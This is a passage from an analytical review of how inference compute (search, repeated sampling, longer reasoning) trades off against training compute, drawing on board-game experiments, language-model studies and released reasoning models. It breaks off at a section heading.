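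Within one game and one fitted formula, the same inference saving is equivalent to seven times as much training compute in strong play as in weak play. The 28× figure is already based on almost the entire span.

At perfect play, there is no trade-off between training and inference compute. The highest possible rating is the sum of the tops of both S-curves, so a program must be at the top of both to reach it. Extra search can't make up for missing training because search already contributes its maximum. The equal-performance curve shrinks to a single point, at the minimum training compute and minimum inference compute needed for perfect play.

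The two analyses differ partly because they varied different things. Jones looked for the combination that used the least compute across all snapshots, so network depth, network width, length of training and number of nodes could all change along a line. A developer following that line can save inference compute by searching less or by switching to a smaller network. Villalobos and Atkinson isolated the effect of search by using only models that followed one rule for how network size grows with training compute. Jones's straight lines also give a single rate for all levels of play, 1.18, which falls between the rates that the S-curves imply for weak and strong play.

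Because a fixed rule sets the network size, more training compute means a larger network, and each node takes more compute to evaluate. For strong players, the equal-performance curve therefore slopes upwards at high training compute. Nobody would choose to train a model there, since it would need more training compute and more inference compute for the same performance.

Villalobos and Atkinson also measured the trade-off in Hex from changing model size and data, as in overtraining, and compared it with the trade-off from search. Combining the two techniques gave a span close to the sum of their separate spans. This makes sense because total compute is the compute per node, which a smaller network reduces, multiplied by the number of nodes, which a shorter search reduces. But they considered this a special case and expected most combinations of techniques to save less than the sum. Search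 and repeated sampling, for instance, both run the model more times, so a developer who already uses one should gain less from the other.

### Go, chess and Connect Four

Search can also add a great deal of strength in other games, but few experiments measure the effects of both training and inference compute. The most famous example of the gain from search is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated its network alone at 3,055 Elo after 40 days of training, and at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which they rated at 3,144.

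A smaller version of the network searched 1,600 nodes in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds would allow very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 nodes. The 2,130 points gained from search then average about 500 Elo per OOM of inference compute. Calculating an exchange rate also requires knowing how much further training would have added at that level. It may have added very little, since Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that AlphaGo Zero's rating hardly improved late in training. If so, more training of the same network could hardly have matched the gain from search.

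Chess gives a more detailed picture of what search adds. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network of 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. It then played against Stockfish, a leading chess program, with fixed search limits for both sides:

| Positions searched per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | |
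| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Searching 1,000 positions instead of 100 added more than three times as many points as searching 100,000 instead of 10,000. If the gain from training stayed constant, the exchange rate would more than triple over this range. In Hex the rate fell as play improved, because training stopped yielding improvements before search did. Here the network is fixed and search has diminishing returns. Inference compute therefore does not always become a better substitute for training compute in stronger systems.

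Some of the decline comes from how Braun ran the larger searches. To save time, they examined 4 or 16 positions at once, so they chose each position before the results for some others were available. At 1,000 positions per move, examining 16 at once lowered playing strength by an estimated 45 Elo, which was within the margin of error. An effect this size would explain only a small part of the difference between 469 and 137.

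*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a paper self-published on a chess forum, is unusual in reporting gains from both search and training data. With a fixed network, going from 800 to 12,800 positions per move added 233 Elo, or about 190 per OOM. Eight times more training data added about 90 Elo, or 100 per OOM. If training compute grew in proportion to the data, the exchange rate would be about 0.5 OOM of search per OOM of training.

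I put little weight on this figure. The ratings have errors of around 100 points, as large as the whole gain from data, and the same method had earlier failed to show a difference of about 200 Elo between two versions of the search. The training data also came from positions that Stockfish had already analysed, and counting the compute for that analysis would increase the estimate of training compute.

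Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. Pentago players try to make lines of five on a board with rotating quarters. They expressed their results as power laws, in which the odds of winning grow as a power of the ratio between the two players' compute. The exponent for training compute was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per OOM. Neumann and Gros also calculated an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 Elo per OOM, from the Hex results.

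They could not explain the gap, but suggested that it might come from the games or from the networks, since their own networks had a fixed depth while the Hex networks varied in depth and width. If search were equally valuable in all three games, the exchange rate in Connect Four would be less than half the rate in Hex. An exchange rate measured in one game therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even if both are simple board games.

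Neumann and Gros also compared fully trained Connect Four players that all had the same inference compute per move. This let the smallest networks search up to 100 times as many nodes as the largest, but ratings still rose with network size. The trend failed only among the larger networks, and it extended to larger sizes when the inference budget was bigger.

This comparison put effectively no limit on training compute, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute. It does show that more search is not always the best way to use a runtime saving. A developer might get more from a larger network that takes the same compute to run, but would then need compute to train it.

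The same trade-off could explain why DeepMind's networks were so small. If the pattern from Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have made better use of the training compute behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation, since the games and network designs differ greatly. They note that a smaller network chooses moves faster, which matters in a game with a time limit.

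### What carries over from games

Reducing the compute needed to run AlphaZero's network also reduces the compute needed to train it. Neumann and Gros ran the network about 2,000 times to generate games for every backward pass that adjusted it, so they counted only the compute for generating games as training compute. If running the network took a tenth of the compute, training would take close to a tenth as well. This saving is a direct gain in training efficiency, so an exchange rate between inference and training compute is needed only for the additional benefit of searching more when the finished program plays.

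Like board-game models, reasoning models run inference during training, because reinforcement learning requires them to generate answers to learn from. Pretraining uses existing text instead, so reducing inference compute lowers only part of a language model's training compute. The size of that part depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does.

Reducing search compute also doesn't always make training faster or produce equally useful training data, even in a system that generates all its own data. Braun tested a method that stopped searches early when further search seemed unlikely to help. It removed about 14% of the search during training but shortened each training cycle by only about 3%, because most of the removed search had been running in parallel with other work. Another method gave hard positions more search and easy positions less. Its move choices agreed better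 with those of a much deeper search, yet repeated training runs with it ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. One possible reason is that the shallow searches mostly repeated what the network had already learned.

The S-curves are likely to matter outside games as well. On any test with a maximum score, that score is the equivalent of perfect play, and near it a saving in inference compute can't raise performance. An exchange rate measured on a nearly solved test may therefore be a poor guide to harder tasks, where both training and inference can still improve results.

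The exact rules of a game are harder to replace in other tasks. A chess program can work out the position after any sequence of moves with very little compute, and the rules determine who has won. A model that writes a business plan can't simulate what would happen if someone followed it, and searching longer is of little use if the model can't tell which result is better. Noam Brown, who built the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker, described the ways of using extra inference compute in poker and Go as "relatively domain specific" in an interview with Imbue (*Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023). He saw a general method as an open problem.

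*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes that language models' performance on complex reasoning tasks follows a similar law, depending on model size, training compute and inference compute together. It cites the trade-off in games as support, but acknowledges that evidence for language models was then limited because training them in this way takes so many resources. Language models also have to handle many kinds of task. More training compute can improve performance on all of them, whereas inference compute improves only the answer it is spent on, by an amount that varies from task to task. The exchange rate measured in Hex covers only one task, so it doesn't show how to average rates across many.

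## Experiments with language models that sample, search and reason

Most questions people ask a language model have no exact rules to search through, but the model can still use extra inference compute to answer the same question many times, revise an earlier answer or write a longer chain of reasoning. Researchers have compared these methods with additional training, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can mark thousands of answers.

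### Counting attempts and counting submissions

The simplest method is repeated sampling. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. A stricter measure, n@k, is the probability of success when the system generates k answers but may submit only n, so it must first filter out the rest.

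Being able to recognize a correct answer matters most when correct answers are rare. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. But if the user can submit only one answer and can't tell which are correct, the chance of submitting a correct one stays at 1%.

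A reliable checker that takes little compute, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, removes this limit because the user can test every answer. A weaker model can then make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. When the success rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. Without a checker, users often take a majority vote and submit the most common answer. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

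### The AlphaCode and Minerva fits

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to published results from AlphaCode, which solves competitive programming problems. In their formula, accuracy follows an S-curve as inference compute grows, and more training makes the curve steeper. They assumed that accuracy eventually reaches 100% if the system can test every program it writes. If it can submit only ten programs per problem (10@k), they let accuracy level off below 100%, at a level that depends on training compute.

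The last column of this table shows what a tenfold runtime saving is worth if the developer uses all of it for more samples:

| AlphaCode setting | Training compute saved | Inference compute added | Average exchange rate | Training gain equal to a tenfold runtime saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten submissions | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 | 4.9× |
| Unlimited submissions, small scale | 2 OOM | 3 to 4 OOM | 1.5 to 2 | 3.2× to 4.6× |
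| Unlimited submissions, near-perfect accuracy | 4 OOM | 6 OOM | 1.5 | 4.6× |
| Unlimited submissions, overall estimate | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2 | 3.2× |

Free checking extends the range over which inference can replace training compute but, surprisingly, doesn't improve the average rate of exchange. With ten submissions, the trade stops after 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference, so even a thousandfold runtime saving is worth no more than a tenfold increase in training compute. With unlimited submissions and a rate of 2 OOM of inference per OOM of training, the same saving is worth about a 32-fold increase.

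The figures for unlimited submissions are much less reliable, though. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated the curve over twice the range of the data. The assumption that accuracy keeps rising to 100% is also doubtful, because pass@k for Minerva, a language model for mathematics, levelled off after a certain number of samples, much as its n@k did. They thought AlphaCode's might well level off too with enough samples, in which case their formula for ten submissions would apply to both settings. For these reasons, they had low confidence in the 6 OOM figure.

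From these fits and their work on overtraining, pruning and Hex, they drew a rule of thumb. One technique can save about 1 OOM of either training or inference compute, in return for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. For trades that save training compute, they expected the amounts to vary with the task:

| Task | Training compute saved | Inference compute added |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | about 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOM |
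| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | about 2 OOM | 2 to 3 OOM |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 3 to 4 OOM | 5 to 6 OOM |

They estimated that combining techniques could save 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of training compute, but expected little benefit from combining more than two. Two orders of magnitude is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, not counting improvements in algorithms.

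These estimates date from July 2023, before the first reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson had no curve for chain of thought because they found little data on how it scales. A model at that time either wrote out its reasoning or didn't, so there was no amount of reasoning to vary.

### When the checker is missing or makes mistakes

Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, tested the same models with and without a checker. They used Code Llama, a family of programming models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. One answer from the largest model takes 10.4 times as many FLOP as one from the smallest, so they let the smallest make about ten attempts for each attempt by the largest.

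The smaller models did better when unit tests were available to pick out a working program. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, the 7B and 13B models (7 and 13 billion parameters) outperformed the 34B and 70B models at every inference budget, by up to 15%. On the harder APPS tasks, the 13B model did best at almost every budget, but the 7B model fell slightly behind at larger budgets. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a task of a given difficulty may require a minimum model size.

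The small models also took far less training. Llama 2 7B, from the family on which Code Llama is based, was about ten times faster to pretrain than the 70B version. On the easier tasks, the large models used more training compute but performed no better at equal inference compute. This agrees with Roberts and colleagues, whose scaling law favours small, overtrained models when a user can make several attempts.

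Without the unit tests, the result reversed. Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7B model's answers by the probability a language model assigned to them, and submitted the top one. Ranking with larger models improved the results, but not enough to match a single answer from a larger model at the same inference budget.

The 70B model used 10 times as much FLOP as the 7B model, but its measured running time was 14 times as long. *Kinetics* (2025) argues that research on test-time scaling has largely overlooked the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory. The exchange rate between inference and training can therefore be different when measured in time rather than FLOP, as it can when measured in money.

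Unit tests also make mistakes, because a program can pass them and still contain a bug. Suppose that correct programs always pass and incorrect ones pass with probability f. If the system keeps sampling until a program passes, the chance that this program is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts can't raise the limit. If 1% of incorrect programs pass, a model that is right half the time reaches 99% accuracy, but one that is right 1% of the time reaches only 50%.

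Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with infinitely many attempts, so for them no exchange rate exists between inference compute and the missing training.

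Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted points for each incorrect program that the system accepted. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even when the compute used for attempts wasn't counted. If the penalty was large enough, a weak model did best by not answering. Most of the problem came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would extend the range over which sampling can replace training.

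Better checkers may be possible in mathematics too. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) looked at problems that a model solves only occasionally, in some cases in 1% of samples or fewer. Even on those problems, more than 90% of the correct solutions graded for the paper had sound reasoning. A checker that can follow the reasoning should therefore recognise many of the rare correct answers.

### Pretraining or test-time compute at equal FLOP

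Hassid and colleagues equalised inference compute but did not count training compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct comparison of pretraining and test-time FLOP in language models. Snell, Lee and colleagues asked whether a developer with a larger total compute budget should train a larger model or keep the small one and use more inference compute on each question.

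The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, tested on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It could use extra compute either to revise its answer repeatedly, after fine-tuning on examples of corrected mistakes, or to search through possible solutions with the help of a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. Neither method had access to the correct answers when choosing what to submit. This mattered for revision because a naive approach turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into incorrect ones, so the system had to choose the best answer from the whole sequence of answers.

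Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best method for each level. Easy questions benefited most from revision, and hard ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method this way could match the standard approach, which samples many answers and submits the highest-scoring one, while using a quarter of the compute (for example, 64 samples instead of 256).

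The large model had about 14 times as many parameters, the same amount of training data and no extra test-time compute. Write X for the small model's pretraining compute, Y for its ordinary inference compute over its lifetime, and M for the ratio of model sizes. The large model then uses M(X + Y) in total. The small model uses X + mY if it multiplies its inference compute by m. Since X is 6N per training token and Y is 2N per inference token, the totals are equal when:

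m = M + 3(M − 1)/R

Here R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. R is low for a model that answers few questions, such as one a laboratory uses to generate training data, and high for a popular commercial service. When R is low, training the small model saves enough compute to do a lot of extra work on each question.

Setting M to 14 gives the small model's budget for each value of R in the experiment. The same numbers give the exchange rate at which the two models would perform equally well:

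| R | Small model's inference compute, relative to one ordinary answer | Relative to the large model's answer | Exchange rate for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× | 18× | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63× | 4.5× | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16× | 1.1× | 0.05 |

The true exchange rate is below the figure in the last column if the small model wins at a given R, and above that figure if the small model loses.

On easy and intermediate questions, the small model generally did better when R was low, so the exchange rate was below 1.1. With revisions, it continued to do better on easy questions as R rose, which implies a rate close to zero. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute barely helped at any budget, and the larger model did better. The exchange rate for these questions is above 1.1, and some of them may not have one.

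Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not interchangeable one for one. They also found that pretraining is usually the better use of compute when R is high. This finding reflects the compute budget, because R determines how much inference can be run with the compute saved on training. R does not affect how well inference compute replaces training compute on a given question.

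Several features of the design make test-time compute look better than it is:

- The large model gave only one answer per question, although it could also have used revisions or search.
- Its training data didn't grow with its size, so it made poor use of its extra training compute.
- The budget leaves out the 2,048 attempts per question that established the difficulty levels. This is eight times the small model's largest allowance.

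*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 1B model with search outperformed a 405B model on the same 500 problems, and that a 7B model beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on these and on harder competition problems. These results don't give an exchange rate between inference and training compute, because the models differ in much more than size and the search relies on a reward model that needed its own training.

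The best search method in that study depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and also found that no method was best in every case. A rate measured with one method is therefore an upper limit on the inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training, since a better method would need less.

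### Larger models or longer reasoning

Developers often use distillation to teach small models to reason, training them on a stronger model's output. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scale or Reason?* whether this is a better use of compute than a larger model that answers directly.

The teacher was Qwen3-235B, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. It answered each prompt twice, once directly and once with a full chain of reasoning. Boizard's team then trained Qwen2.5 students of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on one of the two kinds of answer and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The teacher and prompts were the same throughout, so students of equal size differed only in the format of their training examples.

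At equal size, the reasoning students usually did better than the direct-answer students. On open-ended mathematics problems, the 3B reasoning student outscored the 14B direct-answer student by 55.4% to 53.6%. But reasoning made the outputs 5 to 20 times longer, which increased the compute needed to train and run the model. At equal compute, the direct-answer students were on or near the best available trade-off in most comparisons. The reasoning students reached it only on open-ended tasks, and only at sizes of 7B or more.

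A question's format mattered more than its subject. Boizard's team compared open-ended and multiple-choice questions within law, programming and physics, and reasoning was competitive only on the open-ended questions. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3B reasoning student needed ten times the inference compute of a 7B direct-answer student to reach a similar score. On a code summarisation task, a 7B reasoning student used the same inference compute and 1.3 times the training compute to match a direct-answer student.

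Boizard and colleagues count only the compute for distillation as training compute. They report that distilling a 1.5B reasoning student took 1.6 times as much compute as distilling a 7B direct-answer student with similar results in open-ended mathematics. But pretraining the 7B student's base model takes almost five times as much compute as pretraining the 1.5B student's on the same text. Pretraining normally takes far more compute than distillation, so including it would favour the 1.5B student.

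Their scores allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate with pretraining included. It assumes that the base models of all sizes trained on the same amount of text, and it leaves out distillation:

| Task | Reasoning student | Direct-answer student | Pretraining saved | Inference added | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 3B (55.4%) | 14B (53.6%) | 4.7× | about 1.5× | about 0.3 |
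| General multiple choice | 7B (84.2%) | 14B (82.3%) | 2× | 5× to 7.5× | 2.3 to 2.9 |

On open-ended mathematics, the reasoning student writes about seven times as many tokens, but each token takes less than a quarter of the compute, so the two effects nearly cancel. On multiple-choice questions, it writes 10 to 15 times as many tokens and replaces a model only twice its size. The same kind of training therefore produces exchange rates that differ by a factor of eight or more.

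The paper is less clear about what happens at larger sizes. It reports that no reasoning student matched a direct-answer student with equal training compute, but it also places reasoning students of 7B and above on the best trade-off for both training and inference. It also reports that the gap narrows as models grow, so reasoning students may overtake direct-answer students near the top of the tested range.

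Much of the extra inference compute in small models was wasted. Incorrect answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, often because the model followed dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting off long answers reduced accuracy as well as compute. Changing the training data worked better. Student models trained on a shuffled set with 25% to 50% reasoning examples improved substantially in mathematics and kept their answers short.

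A model can also use more inference compute without writing more tokens, by running some of its layers repeatedly. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compares a 0.8B model that does this with an otherwise similar model that runs each layer once. After short fine-tuning, the looped model led at every inference budget from half to twice the default. When the other model generated its answers with 1,024 reserved tokens instead of 512, the lead was no longer statistically significant at the default budget, although it remained at larger budgets.

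### Stopping training early

Comparing models of different sizes leaves open what happens if a developer keeps the same model and trains it for less time. Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, tested whether repeated sampling can replace the last part of a training run. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Measure accuracy at intervals during training, and fit a curve to predict the accuracy at the end of the full run.
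2. Measure the current model's accuracy with one, two and four attempts per question, and fit an S-curve to predict its accuracy with more.
3. Find the smallest number of attempts that would match the predicted final accuracy while using less compute in total.
4. Stop training if such a number still exists after a waiting period.

The largest reported saving in training compute is for TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, on HumanEval. With eight attempts per problem, a snapshot from early in training scored 0.45% higher than the finished model did with one attempt, and had used 92.44% less training compute. The saving falls to 85.5% when the inference compute used to test snapshots is included.

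Eight attempts (0.9 OOM of inference) replaced 1.12 OOM of training, an exchange rate of about 0.8. But TinyLlama suits the method unusually well. It was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or some 1,800 per parameter, and the last part of such heavy overtraining adds little. HumanEval also has unit tests, and Amer's team scored the early snapshot by pass@8, which assumes that the tests always identify a correct program. When the early snapshot and the finished model each had eight attempts, the finished model did better.

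Results for Pythia, a family of models with public training snapshots, are harder to interpret. The team compared snapshots after 80,000 training steps with the final models after 143,000. The 2.8B snapshot scored 8.8% on HumanEval with eight attempts, while the final model scored 6.7% with one. But the snapshot scored 8.5% with a single attempt, so the extra attempts don't explain its lead. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a few lucky answers can account for differences of this size.

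The most useful test for an exchange rate used FineMath, a 3B model that the team evaluated during additional training on mathematics. After 50 billion tokens of this training, it solved 15.05% of problems with one attempt. The snapshot after 10 billion tokens needed this many attempts to do as well:

| How the system chooses an answer | Attempts needed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker (pass@k) | 2 | 0.4 |
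| Reward model | more than 4, at most 16 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Majority vote | more than 4, at most 16 | 0.9 to 1.7 |

Replacing the perfect checker with a realistic one at least doubles the rate. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. All the reported scores are whole numbers of problems out of 93, so the two snapshots' single-attempt scores, 12.90% and 15.05%, differ by only two problems. The snapshot taken after 30 billion tokens scored lower than both.

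Amer and colleagues also calculate how much a developer can use the model before the extra inference compute cancels the training compute saved. Let r be the fraction of training compute that remains and λ the factor by which sampling multiplies inference compute. The limit is then 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) inference tokens for each token of the original training run. The 6 comes from their assumption that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. The usual estimates of 6N for training and 2N for inference imply a factor of three, which halves the limit.

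With the corrected factor, TinyLlama at eight attempts breaks even after about 0.8 trillion tokens of ordinary use, less than half the size of its original training set. Amer's team highlights a much higher limit of 70 billion answers, but assumes that sampling adds only 20% to inference compute, whereas eight full attempts add 700%. Early stopping therefore makes most sense for a model that its developer will use lightly or soon replace.

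The method also requires the model to have some ability already. TinyLlama solved none of the problems in a harder mathematics set until the team trained it further. The largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, had already finished its main training, and the team stopped only a short fine-tuning run early.

The kind of training a developer cuts also matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to make them better at chess puzzles. They varied the compute for each stage separately. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the success rate with one attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, it added little or nothing for models larger than 20 million parameters, and further pretraining often helped more.

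Where a checker is available, sampling may therefore replace reinforcement learning fairly easily but be a poor substitute for pretraining. Shen and colleagues offer a partial explanation. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model choose moves it already preferred, which repeated sampling would have found anyway. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, so sampling can't fully replace it. A single exchange rate for all training compute would not reflect this difference.

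### Difficulty, missing knowledge and model size

In Snell's experiment, a question's difficulty depends on how often the model being tested solves it, so the same question can be too hard for a small model and trivial for a large one. Extra inference compute helps most between these extremes, when the model solves the question sometimes but not reliably.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking helped mainly the models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit for larger ones was mostly close to zero. Boizard and colleagues found the opposite pattern on open-ended tasks, where reasoning was worth the extra compute only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. These results are compatible if larger models no longer need help with simple tasks but can make better use of long reasoning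 on harder ones. Neither result supports using a single correction for model size.

Even when repeated sampling works, refining it may add little. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a 120B open model that took a majority vote over its answers solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 competition problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Varying the prompts, the randomness of the sampling or the mix of strategies did not improve on the plain vote.

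Questions of fact are the clearest case in which inference compute can't replace training, because a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact it never learned. In the Qwen3 comparison, thinking barely improved knowledge recall on either easy or hard questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) distinguishes tasks on which a model lacks information from tasks on which it has the information but hasn't worked out the answer. More computation helps mainly with the second kind.

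A search tool can change whether extra test-time compute helps with a task. The same paper tested a model on questions about facts that are hard to find. When the model could search for documents, more test-time compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its rate of made-up answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. The exchange rate between inference and training compute for factual questions therefore depends on the model's tools as well as the model itself.

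## Exchange rates inferred from released reasoning models

Researchers outside AI companies can't afford to train many versions of a large reasoning model, so most controlled experiments use small ones. But the scores and output lengths of released models are public, and analysts have estimated the training compute of many of them. Three analyses use such figures to compare longer reasoning with more training. Their estimates are about 2, 1.4 and 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute per OOM of training compute. They differ so much partly because each analysis counts a different kind of compute.

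### How much pretraining would match a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, did much better on science and mathematics tests than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores. They fitted an S-curve that predicts test scores from pretraining compute within one model family, such as the GPT series, and found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.

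On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 at its high setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two sets of competition mathematics problems and several other models. Their central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. They thought reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to these models' training compute, so very little of the gain came from physical training compute.

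A gain of 10 combines the effect of reinforcement learning with that of longer answers, so it isn't yet an exchange rate. The two effects can be separated using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the same trained model can answer with or without "extended thinking". Ho and Berg assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the step from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking accounted for about half of the gain in orders of magnitude, and extended thinking accounted for the rest. Extended thinking also multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

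Ho and Berg's figures imply an exchange rate, although the two did not calculate it themselves. Half of a tenfold gain, on a log scale, is 0.5 OOM, or a factor of about 3.2. The extra tokens are 1 to 1.3 OOM of inference compute. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a rate of 2 to 2.6, so a tenfold reduction in inference compute is equivalent to 2.4 to 3.2 times as much pretraining compute.

This rate is sensitive to the total gain, which Ho and Berg knew only to within a factor of ten either way:

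| Total gain from reasoning | Half due to extended thinking | Exchange rate with 10× the tokens | Exchange rate with 20× the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 30× | 5.5× | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 100× | 10× | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The even split is also doubtful. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord plotted scores from the same data against output length and found that the older model fell only slightly below the newer model's trend line. He concluded that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in his example. If longer reasoning produced the entire tenfold gain, 1.5 OOM of inference replaced 1 OOM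 of training. The central estimate is therefore compatible with any rate from 1.5 to 2.6, depending on how one divides the credit.

Better algorithms also distort the S-curve. Later GPT models had more training compute than earlier ones, but also better training methods, and the curve counts the whole improvement as an effect of compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so matching o1 appears to take less compute than it really would. Ho and Berg's gains could be too low for this reason, as they acknowledged, and higher gains would mean a lower exchange rate.

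They also acknowledged that some of the test questions may have been in the training data, and that OpenAI may have built o3, the successor to o1, from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They noted that the largest gains correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

The gain from reasoning also depends on the task. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing a photograph's location, so using cheaper inference for longer reasoning would be equivalent to little extra training on those tasks.

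### How many more tokens a less-trained model needs

Ruiloba Portilla, whose study also measured the trend towards overtraining, directly compared released models with different amounts of training. He matched benchmark runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch's estimates of training compute. For GPQA Diamond, he sorted the runs into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, and then into eight bands by number of output tokens. He averaged the ten best scores in each group, which gave a curve of score against tokens for each band of training compute.

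Ruiloba Portilla then compared the curves at a score of 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach it, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He gives the exchange rate as 1.4 OOM of inference compute for 1 OOM of training compute.

The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOM, not 1.4. A difference of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25 and would require 2.8 million tokens. The error may have come from reading "14 times" as "1.4 OOM". Both figures fall within the 1 to 2 OOM range of Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, so his conclusion that the data agree with the rule still holds, but it is easy for a result to fall within a range that wide.

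The width of the bands matters more than the slip. Two models in bands one OOM apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so the exchange rate could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 2.3 even if every estimate of training compute is exact. Most of these estimates are for closed models whose developers have not published a figure.

Tokens are also a poor substitute for FLOP in this comparison, as Ruiloba Portilla notes. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less compute. The size of the correction depends on how developers used the extra training compute:

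| Use of 10× more training compute | Compute per token of the larger model | Extra inference FLOP of the less-trained model | Exchange rate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data only | 1× | 14.4× | 1.16 |
| Model size and data equally | 3.2× | 4.5× | 0.66 |
| Larger model only | 10× | 1.4× | 0.16 |

The middle row corresponds to compute-optimal training. Since developers now favour small, overtrained models, the truth may lie between the first two rows.

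The points along each curve also belong to different models. Newer models tend to use more tokens and to score higher, partly because their training was better. Attributing the whole difference to tokens overstates how well inference substitutes for training, which lowers the estimated exchange rate. The study gives one other rough estimate, from a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies an exchange rate of about 1 when inference is measured in tokens.

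### Where longer reasoning stops helping

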